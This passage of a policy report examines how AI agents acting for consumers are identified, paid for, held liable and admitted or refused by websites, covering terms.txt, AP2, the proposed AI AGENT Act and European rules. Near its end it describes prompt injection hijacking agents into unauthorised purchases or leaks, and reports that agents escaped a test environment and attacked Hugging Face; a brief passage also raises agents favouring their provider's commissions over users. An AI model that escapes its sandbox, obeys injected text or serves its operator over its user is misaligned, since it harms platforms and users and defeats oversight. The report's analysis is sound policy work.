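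NIST itself is further behind, at least for consumers. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. The project would begin with agents inside companies. External agents from untrusted sources, which to an airline include the traveller's agent, would come later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and that the project was still at the planning stage in November. In September, NIST did finish its general guidance on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

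### A subscriber's agent buys one article

Chowdhury's *terms.txt* combines identity, permission and payment in a single exchange. Suppose the traveller subscribes to the magazine, and her agent wants its premium guide to Lisbon. The magazine might publish these terms in the format Chowdhury proposes:

```text
Path: /guides/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent     charge 0.01 USD/request use=reference delegation=read:guides
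Purpose: train-ai  deny
```

An unsigned request for a guide gets a refusal and an invitation to sign. An agent has to pay one cent and show that a subscriber sent it, while training crawlers can't have the guide at any price. The exchange then goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the visit, the traveller's identity provider gives the agent a delegation token, and a payment service gives it a voucher for one cent.
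2. The agent sends a request signed with Web Bot Auth. The signature also covers its stated purpose, the token and the voucher.
3. The magazine's server checks that the request is recent and not a copy, that the token lets this operator read the guides, and that nobody has already spent the voucher.
4. The server sends the guide with a signed receipt. Without a voucher, the agent would have received a 402 code and the price.

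The token contains a pseudonym that only the magazine sees, so the magazine learns that the agent is acting for a subscriber but not which one. The magazine has to trust the identity provider to issue these tokens only to subscribers. The token works for only one operator, so another operator that stole it couldn't use it.

The receipt records the operator, the pseudonym, the stated purpose, the page, the time and the version of the terms. The server also adds it to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so the magazine can't change earlier entries without being noticed.

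The subscriber also pays a cent because Chowdhury's sample file includes such a charge. The magazine could change "charge" to "allow" if the subscription already covers an agent's ordinary reading.

The server enforces all this before it hands over the guide. Afterwards, the magazine can only look for signs that the agent's stated purpose was false. The terms allow only "reference" use, so if the whole guide turns up in a chatbot's answers, the signed request shows which operator broke them. The magazine has to rely on the contract to keep the operator from secretly training a model on the text. Chowdhury acknowledges this, and also that the exchange can't make a scraper sign anything.

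It is also one independent researcher's prototype, about 600 lines of code. Chowdhury tested it on a single machine, not with real visitors. The tests cover three ways around the checks that an earlier version had allowed, and other people would probably find more. In one of the three, two identical requests could both succeed if they arrived while the server was still looking up a key.

### Signed purchases

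The payments industry has its own proposals for larger purchases, such as airline tickets. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", which are cryptographically signed statements of what the user has agreed to buy. If a traveller is present when her agent reaches the checkout, the airline signs the contents of the basket and she signs a mandate for that ticket at that price. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, she signs a mandate in advance with her conditions, such as one return ticket to Lisbon in May for under £150. A further mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.

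If she later disputes the charge, her bank can compare the ticket with what she signed. This works well for a price or a date, but less well for "a comfortable hotel", since she and the seller could easily disagree about what that means. A signature proves that she approved a purchase, but not that her agent described it to her properly.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop to tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth, but the shop checks the signature against keys that Visa vouches for. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can pass on details that help the shop recognise an existing customer. But because the agent signs, not the traveller, the signature can't prove that she agreed to a particular ticket.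 A shop could sensibly use the protocol alongside a mandate.

Google launched AP2 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Visa named Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe among the companies that had given early feedback. These lists show that the industry is interested, but they are poor evidence of adoption, because a company can announce support for a protocol long before any customer buys something with it.

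### Finding the agent afterwards

Suppose the traveller's agent is meant to reserve one room at the guesthouse in Lisbon. The guesthouse lets people hold a room for 24 hours without paying. The agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps renewing holds on all six rooms, and the owner turns other guests away for a week before she works out what is happening.

If the agent has its own identifier, the guesthouse owner can report the copy that holds her rooms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the identifier could also link to a responsible person, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. If other guesthouses report the same identifier, the operator can stop that agent and tell the traveller. An access token wouldn't allow this, because each site issues its own tokens and can't match them to another site's. Identifiers can also show which agent created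 another, which matters when an agent splits a task among several helpers.

Reports about an agent could accumulate into a record. *IDs for AI Systems* compares an AI system's identifier to the number on an aircraft's tail, which investigators can use to look up that aircraft's incidents and repairs. The comparison suits a long-running agent better than one that exists for ten minutes to book a room and has no history. For short tasks, a record for the operator or the model version would be more informative. Either kind of record needs protection from false reports, since a rival guesthouse could invent some. Someone could also steal an identifier and misbehave under it, so investigators shouldn't treat it as conclusive evidence.

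Logs can provide details that the identifier leaves out. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that every agent in a company have a named human owner and an audit record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The operator of a consumer's agent holds the most detailed log but may also be the company that the guesthouse wants to sue, so sites have good reason to keep signed records of their own, as with Chowdhury's receipts.

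Sites and their suppliers can also punish an operator without going to court. Lee and Becker write that a bot that abuses a site's stated limits on reusing content will lose its "Verified" status with Cloudflare. Since July 2026 that status hasn't guaranteed entry, but a bot without it is blocked by default. The threat of losing it could deter an operator from republishing paid articles. Removing it wouldn't compensate the guesthouse owner, though, and would shut out all the operator's other customers. The penalty seems better suited to repeated misconduct than to one faulty agent.

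Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which would let people undo what an agent did. A hotel can easily release rooms that an agent booked, but that won't bring back the guests who booked elsewhere. If purchases were easy to reverse, shops would find it harder to predict their sales, and users and developers would have less reason to be careful. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks through insurance, with the user paying part of each loss.

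### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable £140 ticket for June when the traveller had asked for May. The contract rules on software errors largely determine whether she can cancel it. If she can't, she will want the operator or the developer of the model to cover the loss.

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another (the principal). An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. But a court might find that the company operating the AI agent agreed to act for the user. The company would then have to follow the user's instructions with reasonable care and compensate the user for any loss caused by failing to do so. Most operators would reply that they only supply software, and would point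 to terms of service that limit their liability. Consumer law doesn't always let them rely on such terms.

Agency law also protects the airline if it reasonably believed that the traveller had authorised the purchase (a doctrine called apparent authority). South and colleagues argue that a delegation token would reduce such guesswork. A token would sometimes help the traveller too. If she had shared her password, the airline would have seen an ordinary purchase, but if her token allowed only May departures and the airline sold a June ticket anyway, it can hardly say it was misled.

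In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for itself. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. The case supports a claim against an agent's operator better than one against the traveller who uses the agent. She uses it for her own purposes, as Air Canada used its chatbot, but she didn't put it on the market and can't inspect or repair it.

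The model's developer is often the same company as the operator. Where it isn't, the developer has usually never dealt with the traveller, and it was the operator that chose the model and decided when the agent must ask for confirmation. A developer that knew its model confused dates and kept quiet about it would be in a weaker position. A fair division might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who should usually bear the £140 |
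|---|---|
| She typed "June" by mistake | The traveller |
| She approved a June ticket on a clear confirmation screen | The traveller |
| The agent misread her request and didn't ask | The operator |
| The airline ignored the dates in her token | The airline |
| The developer hid a known fault with dates | The operator, which can then claim from the developer |

Some of this goes beyond what is clearly law now. The main argument for making operators pay for malfunctions is that operators can prevent them most cheaply and can spread the cost of the rest across all their customers. Agents would become somewhat more expensive, and a small operator might need insurance to stay in business. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home is her own operator, so she would bear the loss herself.

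### Who pays for the empty rooms

The guesthouse owner has no contract with the operator, and perhaps none with the traveller, since nobody paid for the holds. She would have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. To prove negligence, she would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her a foreseeable loss.

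The traveller asked for one room, which isn't careless. It would be different if she had seen the six holds and let them continue, or had told the agent to keep the rooms empty. The operator looks more likely to be liable, because it could have limited how many holds an agent places for one request. Earlier reports of the same fault would make the owner's case much stronger. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer was careful, but the law has no settled equivalent for AI agents.

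Even a careless operator might not have to pay. The owner has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and English and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence between strangers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help her much either, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost bookings. It covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets people claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. It can also make the maker of a defective component liable, which might include a model's developer.

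### Tracing agents without watching users

The records that would help the owner find a faulty agent could also reveal a lot about its user. If one OpenID provider handles all the traveller's permissions, it can see every site where her agent uses them. South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym, but her permissions would still go through the provider. They also consider Verifiable Credentials, a standard that lets her prove a single fact, such as that she subscribes, without going through one provider each time. However, developers have less ready-made software for renewing and revoking these credentials.

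Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But the intermediary's data could leak, and people with good reasons to hide, such as whistleblowers, might not trust it. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that governments could force operators to name their users, and that companies could rank people by their agents' records and unfairly refuse some of them. Lee and Becker concede that Cloudflare's own system of trust may not extend to users who can't "afford to be identifiable".

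These are strong reasons not to demand an identifier everywhere. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends them mainly where an agent can do real damage, for example by moving large sums or contacting people, and would still let agents without one use services. So the guesthouse could ask for an identifier before it holds a room, but not before it shows photographs of one. The operator shouldn't have to name the traveller just because the owner sends an angry email. It can stop the agent, release the rooms and let a court decide whether the traveller should be named. The owner could also limit how many rooms her site will hold without payment, which would have saved most of her week's bookings without identifying anyone.

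## When may a site refuse a user's agent?

A limit on unpaid holds would protect the guesthouse, but its owner might prefer to refuse agents altogether. Many people would say she can do that without giving a reason, because it's her website and she chooses whom to serve. Pattison and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that a site should admit a user's agent unless it has a good enough reason to refuse.

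The two starting points often lead to the same result, since most owners who refuse agents have some reason. The results differ when that reason is weak, unproven or secret.

### The proportionality test

To decide which reasons are good enough, Pattison and colleagues borrow a test that courts use when a government limits someone's rights. A site may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and the restriction must meet three conditions:

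1. **Rational connection.** The restriction is well suited to reducing the risk.
2. **Necessity.** No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. **Balance.** The costs of the restriction don't outweigh its benefits.

A risk is concrete if there is evidence about the kind of agent in question. The evidence can be past incidents or misuse, or safety tests that reveal a credible way for such agents to do harm. Speculation about what agents might do isn't enough. Some aims never justify a refusal, such as keeping users' data locked in or protecting the site from competitors.

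This standard is demanding for a guesthouse. Courts apply it to governments partly because people can't easily escape a government, whereas a traveller can book a room elsewhere. Pattison and colleagues extend it to private companies, arguing that they too have power over what others may lawfully do. Amazon has such power, but the owner of a six-room guesthouse in Lisbon hardly does. It seems reasonable to expect more justification from sites that are harder for people to do without.

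### Load and fraud

Suppose the comparison site blocks all agents because it slows down every evening. If training crawlers cause most of the load, the block won't help much, so it fails the first condition. If agents cause it, the site could cap each operator's requests instead, so a complete block fails the second. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If so, the cap could be quite low.

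The guesthouse owner may not know how to cap an operator's requests, and her hosting company may offer only a switch that blocks all AI traffic. A strict judge would say she should use the less restrictive measure because it exists, while a more lenient one would expect this only if it were available to her. The lenient reading seems fairer, because the traveller can still phone.

Fraud is a harder case, because a less restrictive measure may stop most of it but not all. Suppose agents place 100,000 orders a month with the airline, and ten of them are fraudulent, at an average loss of £300. The airline could ban agents, but each customer would then spend five minutes booking by hand. It could instead ask customers to confirm each order, which takes ten seconds and catches eight of the ten frauds.

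| Measure | Fraud prevented in a month | Customers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Ban agents | £3,000 | 8,333 hours |
| Ask customers to confirm | £2,400 | 278 hours |

The ban might meet the second condition, since confirmation doesn't stop every fraud. But it fails the third, because it takes about 8,000 hours to save another £600, or roughly 7p an hour.

The calculation is less convincing if the thieves want passport details instead of money, because people will disagree about how many hours one stolen identity is worth. They will also disagree about how much evidence the airline needs before it can refuse agents. If it has to wait for real incidents, some people will be harmed first, but if it needs no evidence, it can justify any refusal by imagining a fraud. Accepting the results of safety tests is a sensible compromise, as long as the airline tests agents like the ones its customers use.

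### Lost income and rival agents

Pattison and colleagues write that protecting advertising income "may" be an illegitimate reason to block agents, since readers are already free to use ad blockers. But later in the paper they allow restrictions based on cost if agents destroy that income before publishers can replace it. The two passages could therefore lead to opposite results for the magazine.

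The three conditions give a clearer answer, which is to charge agents rather than block them. A charge is less restrictive, and it is more reliable because it doesn't depend on users then visiting in person. Half a penny per fetch would match what the hotel pays per view. If an operator won't pay, the magazine can reasonably refuse its agents. The magazine may also turn away readers who use ad blockers, so seeing an agent as just another ad blocker is not a good reason to object to the charge.

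Now suppose the airline launches its own booking agent and blocks everyone else's. If its aim is to protect its product, the block is unjustified whether or not it meets the three conditions. But the airline will probably say that the aim is security, which outsiders will find hard to disprove. They can test the claim by checking whether the airline's own agent has to follow the same rules. If outside agents must get the customer's confirmation for every order, but the airline's agent can buy a ticket without it, the rule probably isn't about security.

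The airline could answer that it can inspect its own agent's code and logs but not those of an outside agent. That may justify some extra checks on outside agents, but not a ban on those that can pass them.

### A forum meant for people

An agent could do harm on a forum for people whose partners have died even if it didn't overload the site or defraud anyone, because members write there expecting other bereaved people to read and answer. Pattison and colleagues accept that some such spaces may keep agents out, but they treat this as exceptional and want a concrete justification.

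That condition fits the forum badly. The harm is that members stop trusting that replies come from people, and they may leave before the owner can prove it. Labelling agents' posts would help, but many people wouldn't want condolences from software even with a label. Here it seems enough that the members want the rule. Wikipedia's editors had more evidence of harm when they blocked TomWikiAssist, because they had already spent time checking its articles.

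A grief forum that bans agents from posting still has to decide whether they may read. A widow's agent could look up how others dealt with a pension provider without disturbing anyone. But members who wrote about their grief for a small group may not want an AI company to hold a copy. A rule against all agents could also shut out a member who can't type and relies on one to write down her words. The forum could allow agents that only transcribe and still forbid those that compose replies.

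### The case for the owner

The simplest argument for letting sites refuse whomever they like is that a site is its owner's property. The owner pays for the servers and deals with the complaints when an agent makes a mistake. A shopkeeper who turns away a customer's assistant doesn't have to prove that a gentler measure would have failed. Having to justify each refusal would also be a burden, especially for small sites.

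Pattison and colleagues reply that the law has long protected tools that come between a site and its reader, including screen readers and ad blockers. They add that large platforms present themselves as open and neutral, partly to avoid liability for what their users do, and so shouldn't dictate how people use them. The argument about protected tools works better for an agent that reads a page than for one that places orders. The argument about neutrality applies to marketplaces and social networks but not to the magazine, which is responsible for every article it publishes.

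Property rights have also never been absolute. English common law has long required innkeepers to take in travellers unless they have a reasonable ground for refusing. But that duty protects travellers who might otherwise have nowhere to sleep, and it doesn't obviously extend to software that books a room for them.

Security is a more serious objection, because an agent can be dangerous even when its user is honest. In a prompt injection attack, text on a web page or in an email gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that attackers could use this to make agents buy things without permission or reveal confidential information. The firm also describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack.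 A later investigation estimated that about 700 agents took part.

Those agents were running experimental models and had not gained entry under any access rule. The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of what would happen if shops had to admit their customers' agents. But a platform that opens an interface to thousands of outside agents gives attackers more opportunities.

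Pattison and colleagues reply that they defend access only for authenticated agents that stay within what their users authorised, and they admit that serious dangers remain. Authentication doesn't help much against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has genuine credentials. Spending caps and fresh confirmations work better because they limit the damage without keeping agents out.

Publishers can object that agents deprive them of recognition as well as money. Agents often cite only some of the pages they visit, and a reader may blame the publisher for an error that the agent introduced. Pattison and colleagues want operators to keep sources visible, and point out that chatbots cause the same problem whether or not agents get wider access. They expect licences and small payments to replace some advertising income. They also find the complaint unconvincing when it comes from large platforms,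 which have themselves faced accusations of reusing publishers' work.

That is a fair reply to a platform but not to the magazine, which may go out of business before the new payments bring in much money. The magazine's case for refusing agents that neither pay nor name their sources is much stronger than Amazon's.

### Competition law and the *Trinko* rule

An agent's operator would find it difficult to use American competition law to force a site to admit the agent. *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) involved a statute that required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was serving its rivals badly to drive their customers away. The Supreme Court held that this didn't amount to illegal monopolisation under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building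 valuable things, and that courts are bad at setting the terms on which rivals should deal.

An operator would do better to rely on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which the Court in *Trinko* placed at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. Shopping agents also offer to pay Amazon's full price, but the ski company had ended a long and profitable partnership, and Amazon never had a comparable one with Perplexity's agent.

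Pattison and colleagues see a narrower case for antitrust liability where a company changes its product only to exclude a rival. They cite a manufacturer that redesigned its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. Under one strict test, such a change is illegal if it makes no economic sense apart from the harm to the competitor. Amazon could probably defend itself under that test by pointing to its advertising, though the same argument may fail on proportionality. Agents that ignore sponsored products cost Amazon money, so it has a reason to block them even if it has no interest in harming Perplexity.

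Pattison and colleagues accept most of this and argue for new legislation. *Trinko* doesn't prevent that, because it concerns what courts can require under antitrust law. Congress can still create a duty to share, as it did for telephone networks.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed such a duty in a draft bill on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), the bill aims to let trusted agents securely access major platforms while requiring those agents to act in users' best interests.

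The details below come from the draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), which appears to be close to the introduced bill, S. 5051. The official record of the introduced bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists 25 pages and references to the same federal statutes. The draft is also 25 pages long, and its main provisions match Davis Wright Tremaine's account of S. 5051.

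The draft gives people a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for her. The authority must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent can shop, manage posts and change account settings on the same terms as its user, but has no greater rights than she does.

A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The guesthouse and the magazine could still refuse agents for any lawful reason. The definition includes AI services, so a popular chatbot might have to admit its rivals' agents too.

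Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". The draft treats the five reasons for refusal quite differently:

| Platform's reason | What the June draft allows |
|---|---|
| Load | Usage limits, and fees in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access |
| Fraud | Refusal of agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud or fail the platform's published security standards |
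| Lost advertising income | No specific ground for refusal |
| Its own competing agent | Nothing, as rivals must get a functionally equivalent interface |
| A space meant for people | No specific exception |

A platform could also refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered or its user has withdrawn her consent. When it refuses an agent on security grounds, it must give the provider its reasons and report them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The provider gets a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC. This resembles the proportionality test but is less demanding of the platform. The FTC can overrule a refusal that is arbitrary or unsupported by the information the provider submitted, whereas Pattison and colleagues would also ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

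The lack of an exception for spaces meant for humans could matter on a social network. Even if a bereavement group had only 300 members, the network hosting it would have to let agents manage their users' "online interactions". The network might try to justify a ban on agents as a privacy standard. The FTC could also write special terms for such groups, though its power to do so covers "specific commercial settings".

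In return for access, agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. An agent couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm or ignore her instructions. It could use her data only for the task, not for advertising or profiling. It would have to act with ordinary care, keep records she could inspect, and get her express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. She couldn't waive these duties by accepting the terms of service.

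Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use an interface, and the FTC could remove those that break the rules. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation. The draft also treats someone who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so a traveller with an open-source agent on her laptop would have to register with the FTC even to buy one ticket through the interface. That seems excessive.

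### Criticism and prospects

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user. The bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface. Perplexity's Comet, the subject of the main court case, works in the browser, so the bill wouldn't directly settle that dispute.

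The firm also notes that the bill doesn't determine when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who pays when an agent acts without authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected, the duties to her might support a complaint to the FTC, but the bill doesn't settle whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss.

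*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) raises a different set of problems with the June draft. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. Nobody can produce a reliable record of why an agent did something, and when several agents work together it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. The draft would require only records of an agent's actions, which operators can already keep, but those records would often be too little to prove disloyalty. If an agent books a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, it may have favoured the provider or misjudged what the user wanted.

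Goodman also worries about who would enforce the rules. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under political control could delay registering a company the president dislikes, or overlook a favoured platform's refusals. Independent certifiers, which the draft allows, would somewhat reduce the risk of delay, but the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise.

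The bill is very unlikely to pass in its present form. Warner introduced it without cosponsors, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so after early January 2027 someone would have to reintroduce it in the newly elected Congress. Pattison and colleagues think limits on platforms could appeal to both parties, because the left distrusts platforms' economic power and the right distrusts their influence over opinion. But Warner proposed similar access rules for social networks in 2019, and Goodman notes that Congress never adopted them.

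### Rules in Europe and the UK

The EU already has a similar law, the Digital Markets Act. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates, including Amazon's marketplace. One of its rules gives users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data those users have generated on a platform. An agent's operator could use this rule to get a customer's order history. But the rule doesn't give the agent a right to place orders, and the Act's rules on connecting with other companies' products mainly concern operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging. Goodman sees Warner's draft as following the Act's approach and expects it to run into difficulties, because the EU has had trouble enforcing these rules against Meta and Apple.

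The UK leaves more to its regulator. Under a 2024 statute, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in an activity and then write rules for it, which could cover access for agents. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. If a British shopper's agent can't get into an online shop, the regulator would have to designate the shop's owner and then write a rule about agents before the shopper could rely on this statute.
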